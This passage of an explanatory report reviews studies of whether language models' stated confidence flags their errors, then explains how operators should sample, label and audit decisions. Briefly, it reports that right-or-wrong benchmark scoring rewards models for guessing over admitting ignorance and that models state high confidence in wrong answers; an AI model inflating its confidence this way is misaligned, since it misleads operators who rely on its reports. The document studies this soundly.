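| Laya, a model built to output probabilities | 0.07 | 0.74 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Verdict from a second call to the same model | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
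| Stated percentage | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Stated percentages tied for the best ECE, but the operator could not use them to accept any answers automatically. Most of them were close to the model's overall accuracy, which is enough for a low ECE. But no threshold reached even 90% accuracy, so even the answers with the highest percentages were wrong more than a tenth of the time. The verdicts from a second call had almost the same problem. They took only 13 distinct values, and the operator could accept just 0.5% of answers at each of the 90%, 95% and 97% accuracy targets.

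The classifier had a high ECE because it was underconfident, and Platt scaling almost eliminated the error. The underconfidence arose partly because training gave less weight to right answers, and partly because grading was more lenient in the test than in training. Test questions had 1.7 reference answers on average, while training questions had one each. Grading the test answers against a single reference reduced the squared calibration error by about half.

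With the threshold set for 95% accuracy, reviewers would have had to check 38% of the answers. The classifier's review queue contained about 84% of the errors, while a random sample of the same size would have contained only about 38%. In the queue, 43% of the answers were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers.

On the new datasets the classifier still ranked answers fairly well, with a failure AUROC of 0.83, but its old threshold no longer gave the same accuracy. At a threshold of 0.5, 88% of accepted answers were right, down from 95%. Most of this drop occurred because the model answered fewer of the new questions correctly, 65% compared with 81% before. If the threshold had accepted the same shares of right and wrong answers as before, about 89% of accepted answers would have been right.

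To get back to 95% accuracy, the researchers had to choose a new threshold using ground truth from the new datasets, and the classifier's coverage fell to 20.7%. Even a perfect score's coverage would have fallen from 85% to 69% because the model made more errors, but the classifier's fell much further. The other scores could accept at most 0.4% of the new answers at that accuracy.

The study covers a single small model, and about 98% of the test answers came from SQuAD. On the 164 TruthfulQA questions, the classifier's failure AUROC was 0.62 and the second call's was 0.66, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The small model also produced the stated percentages and the verdicts, so a larger one might do better. The questions in the new datasets, like those in SQuAD, were about a supplied passage, so the study doesn't test whether the classifier would work on a different kind of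 task.

### A frontier model and 87 open conjectures

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested a far more capable model on much harder work. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that uses differential equations to study curved spaces. The model had to choose problems it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling and state a probability for each. It then worked on them for about three weeks, using web search, computation and parallel copies of itself.

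The researchers excluded eight problems that someone had solved before the forecasts, and five whose wording was unclear or let the model solve an easier problem than the original. The model solved nine of the remaining 87, and the proof-checking program Lean verified its proofs.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 (5%) |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 (5%) |
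| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 (18%) |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 (38%) |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 |

The model's average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions among the 87 problems, but it solved nine. The ECE was 0.513, and the Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by stating 0.5 for every problem. The probabilities still tended to be higher for solved problems than for unsolved ones (AUROC 0.714). The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a probability of at least 0.75 (24%), and five of the other 70 (7%).

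The evidence for the ranking is weak. With nine successes, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of roughly 0.52 to 0.91. This interval is too narrow because some of the problems were related. One argument settled two of the nine, and another settled three.

The overconfidence is too large to be chance, but the study's design probably exaggerated it. The study included only problems that the model gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, which tends to select those where it overestimated its chances. The study also can't show how the model would have done on problems to which it gave a 10% chance.

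### How both results can hold

The two studies found different problems, so they don't conflict. The small model got 80% of the questions right and its percentages were at about that level, but they ranked the answers poorly, with little relation between a higher percentage and a right answer. The frontier model's probabilities were poorly calibrated, at about 50 points too high, but they still tended to be higher for the more solvable problems. A recalibration curve that mapped 0.525 to about 0.05 and 0.825 to about 0.38 would fix most of that overconfidence, although nine successes are too few to fit such a curve reliably.

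The frontier model also stated its probabilities before it tried to solve anything, whereas the small model wrote its percentage after its answer. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that confidence stated after solving a problem is generally better calibrated, and better at separating right from wrong answers, than confidence stated beforehand. The difference was smallest for factual recall and larger for logic and mathematics. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also separated right from wrong answers better after solving, including on questions translated into Marathi. The conjecture study may therefore understate how well the same model could judge a finished proof.

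An AUROC of 0.714 does not show that the frontier model's scores could support automation. In Alves and Vermeersch's experiment, the second-call verdict had a similar AUROC of 0.72, and an operator could accept only 0.5% of answers at 95% accuracy. Even in the best group of conjectures, the frontier model solved only three of eight. A mathematician could reasonably use these scores to decide which problem to try first, since a wrong choice only wastes time, but an operator who acts on answers without review needs the highest-scoring ones to be almost always right.

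### Fifteen models on 200 questions

Researchers can compare many models by giving them questions with known answers. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 new multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked for an answer and a percentage confidence. A quarter of the questions were about moving objects, such as where a marble ends up when someone turns over a mug with a hole in it. Another quarter required precise arithmetic, and another asked for a particular word from a well-known text. The rest asked about things that were meant to be unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

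Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

A model can do worse than random guessing and still be well calibrated. A model that gets 60% of its answers right and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. By Murphy's decomposition, a constant, calibrated score does worse than the random baseline whenever accuracy is between 25% and 75%, because outcomes are harder to predict in that range than when 75% of the answers are wrong. Flash-Lite's percentages, however, must have been miscalibrated, because its Brier score was above 0.25, the highest a calibrated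 score can have. Nearly all of its percentages were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%.

The best models' percentages helped predict their errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was 82.7% accurate, so stating 82.7% every time would have given it a Brier score of 0.143, where lower is better. Its actual score was 0.103. But the mix of questions may have made errors easier to predict than they would be for most operators. A model can improve its score by stating 25% on questions it recognises as unknowable, even if it can't spot a slip in its own arithmetic. If a company's cases are all of one kind, the percentages might be much less useful for separating errors from correct answers.

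### An audit of flagship models

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, used questions that were more alike. He built a folder of invented financial documents and wrote 41 questions that required the model to connect several of them, such as whether a fund's rules allowed it to buy more of a bond. One flagship model from each of six developers answered every question three times with only the relevant documents and three times with the full folder.

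When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. When given the full folder, it stated at least 90% confidence in 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 averaged 98.4%, and 81.4% of them were right. Sánchez concludes that stated confidence can't be trusted.

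His counts support that conclusion more for some models than for others. The table applies a 90% threshold to the answers from the full folder.

| Model | Coverage | Selective risk | Flagged answers that were wrong | Error capture rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96% | 19% | 4 of 5 | 15% |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 82% | 22% | 10 of 22 | 31% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 90% | 20% | 10 of 11 | 32% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69% | 11% | 14 of 37 | 61% |
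| GLM-5.3 | 70% | 8% | 16 of 37 | 70% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 62% | 7% | 27 of 47 | 84% |

Two models can be equally accurate but differ greatly in how well their confidence scores flag errors. Muse-Spark and Qwen3.8-Max each got 32 of 123 answers wrong, but the threshold caught 10 of Muse-Spark's errors and 27 of Qwen's. More than twice as many of Qwen's answers were flagged for review, which would have caught more errors even if the score were useless, but a larger share of its flagged answers were also wrong.

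The table leaves out 14 answers for which the model gave no numerical confidence. All 14 were wrong, which suggests that an operator should treat a missing score as a flag.

These figures depend on an automatic grader that rejected some correct answers because of their format, such as a date written out in words. Accepting equivalent formats changed 46 answers from wrong to right across the whole experiment. Two of the 41 questions were also defective. Under the original grading, 72% of wrong answers had a stated confidence of at least 80%. Under a provisional regrading, the share was about 50%, so some of the apparent overconfidence came from grading errors. The three attempts at each question aren't independent, so the differences between models are less certain than they would be with 123 independent answers.

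### How many thresholds a stated percentage allows

GPT-5.6-sol's percentages were hard to use partly because nearly all of them were bunched at the top of the scale. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) measured this kind of bunching in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, using nine models and three sets of yes-or-no questions. They excluded two of the 27 model-dataset pairs because too many responses were unreadable, which left 25.

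An operator could set a threshold at between 1 and 13 distinct levels of stated confidence, with a median of 6. In the median pair, 58% of the cases had the same confidence. An operator who wanted to accept the most confident 70% of cases would often have found no threshold that accepted close to that share.

Asking for three decimal places added noise to the scores and made them worse at ranking cases in all six pairs where the researchers tried it. In one pair, the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking, fell from 0.936 to 0.580.

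Token probabilities gave 24 to 91 levels, but they were available for only two of the nine models, and most of the scores were above 0.99. Temperature scaling spread the scores out, which for one model raised coverage at a 5% error rate from at most 5% to between 63% and 75%. Coverage rose only because the thresholds came from a fixed set, spaced about 0.005 apart, which was too coarse for scores so close to 1. An operator who could set the threshold at any value would have had the same coverage without rescaling.

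The most finely graded scores came from asking ten sub-questions about each case and combining the responses with a logistic regression trained on labelled cases. This raised the median number of levels to 228 but didn't reliably improve error detection. AURC was better than for stated confidence in 10 pairs and worse in 12. The weaker models tended to gain the most. For a small Llama model on one dataset, AURC improved from 0.257 to 0.099.

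Sun and colleagues also argue that language models' reputation for unreliable confidence comes partly from how researchers measure it. If a model answers "no" with 95% confidence, a researcher who records the probability of "yes" as 95% instead of 5% will wrongly conclude that the model ranks cases badly. When Sun and colleagues converted the numbers correctly, stated confidence did well at ranking "yes" cases above "no" cases, averaging 0.80 on a scale where 0 is meant to represent chance and 1 a perfect ranking. They think the small number of usable thresholds also contributes to the bad reputation.

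The point about conversion is correct, but it is a weak defense of stated confidence as a way to flag errors. Error flagging uses confidence in the chosen answer, which is 95% in this example with or without the conversion. Alves and Vermeersch and Sánchez both used confidence in the answer, so their results don't contain this mistake.

Ranking "yes" cases above "no" cases is also a different task from ranking right answers above wrong ones. A model that is right 95% of the time and always states 90% confidence will do well at the first task but can't do the second. In the study, GPT-5-nano gave essentially every case the same confidence, so its percentages couldn't rank anything, yet it still scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 should mean chance. One of the other pairs scored only 0.41. The average of 0.80 therefore overstates how much the percentages reveal about errors.

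### Whether more capable models flag their errors better

More capable models make fewer errors, but there is no consistent evidence that their confidence scores are better at flagging the errors that remain. The most favourable results come from ffrench-Constant and colleagues, who found that the larger model had the better Brier score within each family and release. GPT-5 scored 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at the high one. But greater accuracy alone can improve a Brier score, and the larger of Rabanser and Papernot's two Gemma 3 models was no better at ranking its errors. Newer models don't always have better Brier scores. Flash-Lite, the worst model in the test, was among Google's most recent and did worse than the company's previous generation.

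Newer models may make better judges of other models' answers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested a prompt meant to improve the calibration of a judge's stated confidence on a task with yes-or-no verdicts. The prompt improved calibration for nearly all the models and made them use more of the probability scale. It also made older models' verdicts less accurate, but recent flagship models mostly kept their accuracy.

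Other results are discouraging. In Sánchez's audit, GPT-5.6-sol was the second most accurate of the six flagship models with the full folder, but a 90% confidence threshold caught a smaller share of its errors than of any other model's. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) is a small case study in which six frontier models tried to identify a young author. For five of them, confidence was unrelated to being right or was higher when they were wrong. The task is unusual and the cases are few, so the study mainly shows that confidence can fail to flag errors even in strong models.

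*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) examined a small model that runs on users' own devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and the failure AUROC was 0.471, slightly worse than chance.

Some evidence about newer models concerns a related choice, whether to answer at all. *Behold Mythos!*, a report on the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, describes results on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual recall. Fable 5 gave more correct answers than any other model but ranked 15th on a measure of how often a model admits ignorance or declines instead of answering wrongly. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1, which describes the model's abilities and risks, reports that the model declined less often than Mythos 5, gave more correct and more incorrect answers, and had a slightly lower net score. Declining is a cruder signal than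 a confidence score, since a model can also answer and state a low percentage. But an operator who relied on Mythos 5's refusals to catch errors would have missed more of them after upgrading to Mythos 5.1.

The way developers train and test models may explain why confidence doesn't improve automatically with ability. Hu and colleagues point out that most tests score an answer as simply right or wrong, so a model can gain credit by guessing but not by admitting it doesn't know, and that reinforcement learning with the same kind of reward makes calibration worse. Gani and colleagues found that training a model to reason step by step didn't, on its own, bring the confidence of its wording closer to the confidence they measured from its token probabilities, internal states and repeated answers. Developers can train for confidence directly, but this can lower accuracy. Cacioli trained the 4-billion-parameter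 model to state percentages that reflected how often its own repeated answers were right. Failure AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.77, while accuracy on the trivia questions fell from 57% to 50%. His first, preregistered version had made both accuracy and ranking worse, because it left out the questions the model usually got wrong and so gave it almost no examples of low confidence.

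## Sampling operational cases and establishing the right answers

The experiments described so far used questions and images with known answers. An operator usually has decisions and scores but no answers, and can't make up for that by studying the scores alone. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) proves this for an operator choosing between two confidence scores. It constructs two situations in which the system is right half the time, and the scores have exactly the same distribution in both. In the first situation, accepting the top half of cases by one score gives 100% accuracy, and accepting the top half by the other gives 50%. In the second, these accuracies are reversed. Without ground truth, the operator can't tell which situation applies.

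### The steps of a test

An operator can get ground truth from an audit sample, a set of operational cases drawn by a known random rule and checked for the right answer. The order of the steps matters because someone who has already seen the results can easily choose a definition or a period that makes the system look better than it is.

1. Define the decision and what counts as an error. If a system files a nurse's job under "other health worker", somebody has to settle in advance whether that is wrong. Where errors differ in cost, as missed frauds and blocked customers do, record them separately.
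2. Log the input, the unrounded score, the model version and the threshold at the time of each decision. An updated model may give the same case a different score later.
3. Fix the population and the period, such as all card payments in March. Include cases that have no score, since every such answer in Sánchez's audit was wrong.
4. Draw the sample with a random number generator, so that every case has a known chance of selection. Cases that staff pick as "typical" don't have one.
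5. Label the sample without looking at the system's answers.
6. Keep the sample away from anyone who trains the system or chooses its threshold. Once developers have tuned the system on these cases, its results on them will look too good.

### What the review queue can't show

Many operators already have some ground truth because reviewers check every flagged case. In the example of 10,000 decisions, the reviewers would find the 300 flagged errors but learn nothing about the 8,500 accepted cases. With the same review results, the error capture rate would be 100% if the accepted cases contained no errors and 10% if they contained 2,700.

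Checking a few accepted cases as well can still give a badly wrong answer. Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, and it arises when patients who test positive are more likely than others to get the definitive examination, such as a biopsy. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives a made-up example of 500 people who have a scan for cancer.

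| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 50/75 × 100 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 5/40 × 400 = 50 |
| Total | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of the 55 cancers, or 91%. But doctors biopsied three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and only a tenth of those with normal ones, so most of the cancers the scan missed weren't counted. A correction that Begg and Greenes published in 1983 scales the biopsy results for each group up to the group's full size, as in the last column. With this correction, the scan detected 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%. In a test of confidence scores, flagged decisions correspond to abnormal scans and errors correspond to cancers, so the equivalent percentage is the error capture rate.

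The correction assumes that the test result alone determines a patient's chance of a biopsy. If doctors chose the 40 patients with normal scans because they had symptoms, cancer was probably more common among them than among the other 360, so the estimate of 50 is probably too high. An operator who learns about accepted cases mainly from customers' complaints will overestimate the errors among them for the same reason. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) repeats a recommendation to examine a random sample of the people who test negative. The equivalent for an operator is to check a random sample of accepted cases.

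*Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that a test's predictive values stay unbiased if only its result determined who was checked. Here, the predictive values correspond to flag precision and selective risk, so neither needs correcting under that condition. The capture rate does need correcting, because it combines flagged and unflagged cases.

Even a sound correction is unstable when it depends on a handful of cases. Each of the five cancers found after a normal scan represents ten patients. If the biopsies had found two such cancers instead of five, the corrected figure would be 77%; it would be 87% with one and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also simulated studies of 5,000 patients in which a tenth had the definitive test. The true area under the curve was 0.75, but the middle 95% of corrected estimates ranged from 0.58 to 0.86. A study of just 100 patients,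 all given the definitive test, would have been about as precise.

Day and colleagues' own data show that the correction formula can apply one person's result to hundreds of others. In a prostate cancer study, 403 men had three screening tests each, and doctors advised a biopsy if any test was positive. Of the 221 men with three negative results, only one had a biopsy, because software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The formula applies his result to the other 220, so if the biopsy had found cancer, all of them would have been counted as having it.

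In the running example, an operator who checked a random 85 of the 8,500 accepted cases would expect to find two errors, each representing 100 among all accepted cases. Finding two errors would give the correct capture rate of 60%, finding one would give 75%, and finding none would give 100%. The chance of finding none is about 13%. With 850 checks, the operator would expect to find about 20 errors, and one more or less would barely change the estimate.

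### Outcomes that the decision prevents

Even a random sample can fail to help, because some decisions prevent the right answer from being observed. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gave this problem its name and uses bail as its main example. If a judge doesn't release a defendant, the court never learns whether that person would have failed to return.

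In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes meeting the problem while advising a company that made very small loans. He could test the model's refusals of people whom loan officers had approved, because those people had repayment records, but he couldn't test its approvals of people whom the officers had refused. Suppose officers approved 700 of 1,000 applicants, and a new system would approve 600 of those plus 100 of the 300 they refused. If 30 of the 600 defaulted, the default rate among the system's approvals is somewhere between 30 in 700 (4.3%) and 130 in 700 (18.6%). Narrowing that range from these records would require further assumptions.

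Testing a credit score only on approved applicants makes it seem better than it is (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, *Fighting Sampling Bias*, 2024). The most direct remedy is to approve some applicants at random. The German lender Kreditech gave loans to 1,967 customers without scoring them, and *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) reports that their default rate was 1.7 times that of normally approved customers. A payment company could likewise let through a small random share of the payments it would have blocked.

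Random approvals cost money. In a simulation of debt collection in *JUBILEE* (2026), randomising 8% of decisions lowered the collector's expected score, measured in dollars per decision, by about 0.5%. The cost could be much higher in lending, because a lender can lose the whole sum on a loan to someone it would normally refuse. Randomising may be unacceptable where a wrong decision could injure someone.

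The other remedies use existing records and depend on stronger assumptions:

- **Reweighting** gives more weight to approved applicants who resemble refused ones. It assumes that the recorded data explain who got approved. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that this fails if staff overrule the scorecard because of something the data leave out, such as a court judgment for debt. It also can't help with types of applicant whom the bank never approves.
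- **Contraction**, the method proposed in *The Selective Labels Problem*, compares an algorithm with human decision-makers of different strictness. The analyst starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, lets the algorithm detain the riskiest of them until its release rate equals a stricter judge's, and compares how many of the remaining defendants fail to return. The judges must have received similar cases, as they do if the court assigns cases at random.
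- **Expert consistency** fills in missing outcomes. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, propose using cases on which experts consistently agree. If several decision-makers would all refuse a case, the analyst records a bad outcome. That assumes the experts are right, so a prejudice they share ends up in the ground truth.

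*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats these limits formally. Its method gives a single estimate rather than a range only if the recorded data explain which outcomes are missing and every type of case has some chance of having its outcome observed.

A randomised trial can test whether a system helps the people who decide, which is a slightly different question. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, randomised whether judges saw a risk assessment before deciding on bail. The assessment did not make their decisions on cash bail more accurate. The two groups of decisions can be compared despite the missing outcomes, provided that a defendant's behaviour depends on the decision and not on how the judge reached it. For an algorithm deciding alone, the trial still gives only a range, though D'Amour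 shows that combining both arms narrows it.

When no record or trial can supply the outcome, experts can estimate it. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, a decision to limit treatment or a fatal complication meant that nobody could know whether they would have recovered. Three to five experts estimated each of these patients' chances of recovery. The researchers reported agreement with the experts separately from accuracy on patients with known outcomes, and did not treat the estimates as ground truth. Models that ranked the known cases about equally well gave substantially different probabilities for the unknown ones, a difference that testing on known outcomes alone would not have revealed.

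### Spreading the labels across the scores

A simple random sample gives every case the same chance of selection. If the operator drew 1,000 of the 10,000 decisions this way, the sample would contain about 850 accepted cases with 20 errors and 150 flagged cases with 30 errors. The analysis is easy, and the operator can use the same sample to examine any threshold. But if reviewers already check all the flagged cases properly, labelling 150 of them again adds little information.

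The alternative is to divide the cases into score bands, draw a random sample from each band, and weight the results by the size of the bands. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, the number of labels in each band should be proportional to

(number of cases in the band) × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the band's error rate. Suppose the 8,500 accepted cases fall into three bands and the operator can afford 850 labels.

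| Score | Cases | Errors | Labels in a simple random sample | Labels by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.98 | 1,000 | 90 | 100 | 210 |
| 0.98 to 0.995 | 2,500 | 60 | 250 | 280 |
| Above 0.995 | 5,000 | 50 | 500 | 360 |

The formula moves labels towards the band with the most varied results. With this allocation, the operator would need about 18% fewer labels than with a simple random sample to get the same precision.

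Larger savings are possible when cases are grouped by how well the model is predicted to do on them. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (Fogliato, Patil and colleagues, 2024) reports efficiency gains of up to ten times from this on image datasets. The gains depend on good predictions, and an operator testing a score doesn't yet know whether it predicts errors. The operator also doesn't know *p* in advance. One solution is to label in stages, taking more cases from the bands whose results vary most. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) tested this with ten confidence bands on ImageNet. The method did much better than uniform sampling when few cases were labelled, but the advantage shrank as the sample grew.

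The highest score band needs its own share of labels, even if it looks safe. In the table, it contains a quarter of the undetected errors, and reviewers would not otherwise see those cases. Scores above 0.995 imply fewer than 25 errors in 5,000 cases, but there are 50. An auditor who focused on lower scores and labeled only 50 cases from this band would have a 61% chance of finding no errors there, and might conclude that the scores were sound. Confident errors can also be unexpectedly common, as they were in the malware tests by Herzog and colleagues.

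### Reviewers who can see the system's answer

Showing reviewers each decision and asking if it is right can badly distort the result, though it is the quickest way to label a sample. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people marked the themes in quotations from community discussions, some with suggestions from a language model and some without. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

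For the main set of 200 quotations, the overlap between the majority's labels and GPT-4's was 40% when annotators worked unaided and between 81% and 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions. Seeing the suggestions did not save them time. The researchers then scored the same GPT-4 answers against each set of labels. The average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones. One theme, basing decisions on data, appeared in 4 quotations according to the unaided labels and 19 according to the assisted ones.

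Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the effect, and neither did requiring annotators to agree. All five annotators agreed with 8% of GPT-4's labels when unaided and with 38% when the interface highlighted the model's answers in advance. The tasks were subjective and the annotators weren't experts, so some of the suggestions may have improved their labels. But a test that uses such labels partly compares the model with its own answers.

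AI suggestions can also sway experts on questions that have a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. In a smaller study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable from 63% to 23%, but very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

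Reviewers don't always defer to the system. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* found that second readers of mammograms had about twice the odds of correcting a wrong first reading if it came from AI rather than a person. They also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. Distrust is a problem for an audit too, because the measured error rate should not depend on what reviewers think of the system.

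Labellers should therefore not see the system's answer, its score or whether it flagged the case. Suppose labellers who see the answers miss half the errors in accepted cases but check flagged cases more carefully and find every error. In the running example, they would find 300 flagged errors and 100 accepted ones. Selective risk would appear to be 1.2% instead of 2.35%, and the capture rate 75% instead of 60%. Mixing accepted and flagged cases in one unmarked queue keeps labellers from checking the two groups differently.

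### Several labellers, and outcomes that arrive later

Blind labellers still make mistakes. Commonly, two people label each case independently and a third, the adjudicator, decides where they differ. If all three are wrong 2% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their mistakes are unrelated, the adjudicator sees about 4% of cases and the final labels are wrong only 0.12% of the time. But people tend to make mistakes on the same blurred scans and badly worded forms, so the real figure will be higher. If everybody misreads the same instruction, adding labellers won't help. Where the categories are technical, the operator may need expert labellers, as when the US Bureau of Labor Statistics had experts recode a sample to test its automatic coding.

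Later events can show whether some decisions were right. For example, a cardholder disputes a fraudulent payment, or a cancer appears after a negative screen. These outcomes don't depend on a reviewer's opinion, but they take time, so the operator has to set a waiting period in advance and apply it to every case. The absence of a dispute is weak evidence that a decision was right, since some cardholders never read their statements.

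Having experts examine the flagged cases while relying on later events for the accepted ones inflates the capture rate, because the weaker check misses errors among the accepted cases. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* calls this practice differential verification and warns that using a better reference test for positive results makes a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is. In the article's example, a study of lung scans for blood clots, 57 of the 131 patients with normal or nearly normal scans had the definitive test, and doctors relied on follow-up for the other 74.

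### What wrong labels do to the result

Suppose 1% of accepted decisions are wrong, and 2% of the labels are wrong independently of the decisions. With yes-or-no decisions, a case looks like an error if the decision is wrong and the label right, or the other way round:

0.01 × 0.98 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0098 + 0.0198 = 0.0296.

If a system is wrong in 1% of cases and the labels are wrong in 2%, the apparent error rate is about 3%, and two-thirds of the apparent errors are labelling mistakes. A larger sample makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. An operator who knows the label error rate *l* can recover the true rate as (apparent rate − *l*)/(1 − 2*l*), but the result is sensitive to small mistakes in *l*. If the labels were wrong 2.5% of the time and the operator assumed 2%, the corrected error rate would be 1.5% instead of the true 1%.

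Random label errors also make a confidence score look less effective than it is. In the example of 10,000 decisions, if 2% of labels were wrong at random, the count of flagged errors would rise from 300 to about 318 and the count of accepted errors from 200 to about 362. The measured capture rate would fall from 60% to 47%, because most of the correct decisions mislabelled as errors would be among the accepted cases, which are more numerous. Label errors can distort comparisons between groups too. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* cites chest X-ray datasets in which label noise was highest for the oldest patients, so a system could appear to perform worse for them even if it did not.

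The fix that takes the least work is to have experts recheck the apparent errors, of which there are 680 in the example. They would find that about 190 of these were correct decisions, and only about 10 real errors would remain hidden among the other 9,320 cases. The experts should see the two competing answers without knowing which came from the system. This shortcut works only if the first labellers did not see the system's answers. If they saw them and tended to copy the system's mistakes, those mistakes would not appear as disagreements, and nobody would recheck them.

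Label errors affect calibration tests because they change the measured accuracy but not the stated confidence, as *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out. If 2% of labels are wrong, a band of yes-or-no decisions that are 99.5% accurate will appear to be 97.5% accurate, and scores of 0.995 will look overconfident even if they are perfectly calibrated. The correction needs only the average label error in each band, which is much easier to estimate than it is to identify the wrong labels.

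Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, show how to estimate calibration error when every labeller is unreliable. Suppose a labeller marks 8% of true negatives and 84% of true positives as positive. The method replaces each label *A* (1 for positive, 0 for negative) with

(*A* − 0.08)/(0.84 − 0.08),

so a positive label counts as 1.21 and a negative one as −0.11. These values are odd for a single case, but in each score band they average out to the true share of positives. The two rates can be estimated without ground truth from how often three or more labellers agree with one another.

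Hanada and Futami tested recalibration on four tabular datasets with simulated labelling mistakes. On the income-prediction dataset, the original models had a calibration error of 0.066. Recalibrating in fixed bands to the uncorrected labels raised it to 0.092, and using the corrected labels lowered it to 0.008. But on a medical dataset, temperature scaling with corrected labels made calibration slightly worse. The method also assumes that labellers make independent mistakes, and that among cases with the same true answer they err equally often at every score. The second assumption is doubtful when the cases that are hard for the system are also hard for people.

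An operator who sets a threshold using mislabelled cases may end up with far too many reviews. *IntroConformal* (2026) tested this on claims that a vision-language model made about photographs, using a method that aims to keep the error rate below 10%. The system withheld 25% of its claims when the labels were clean, 54% when 5% of the labels were flipped at random, and 77% when 15% were flipped. The true error rate fell from 5.4% to less than 0.1%, so the random mistakes made the threshold much stricter than the 10% target required. Mistakes that mostly mark wrong outputs as correct could make the threshold too lax instead.

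### Cases with no single right answer

Labellers can also disagree because a case is ambiguous. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, had people relabel images of digits, with about six labels per image. In a sample from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the majority answer differed from the original label for about 3% of images. In a collection of artificial digits designed to be ambiguous, it differed for about 33%. People disagreed on four-fifths of the artificial images, so choosing a single correct digit would often have been arbitrary.

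Pavlovic and colleagues consider expected calibration error unsuitable for such tasks because it uses only the probability of the top answer, so they compare all of the model's probabilities with the spread of human answers. But *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) observes that such measures test calibration, not the quality of decisions. If 60% of moderators would remove a comment and 40% would keep it, a model that gives those probabilities matches the moderators exactly, but the operator still has to decide what to do with the comment.

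For an audit, the simplest solution is to let labellers mark a case as having no single right answer and to count those cases separately. Suppose an audit of 1,000 accepted decisions finds 20 that are clearly wrong and 30 on which qualified labellers still disagree after discussion. The error rate is 2% if the disputed decisions all count as right and 5% if they all count as wrong. If the operator's limit is 3%, collecting more labels won't show whether the system meets it, so the operator has to decide what the system should do in the disputed cases.

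## Estimating error rates, setting a threshold and watching for change

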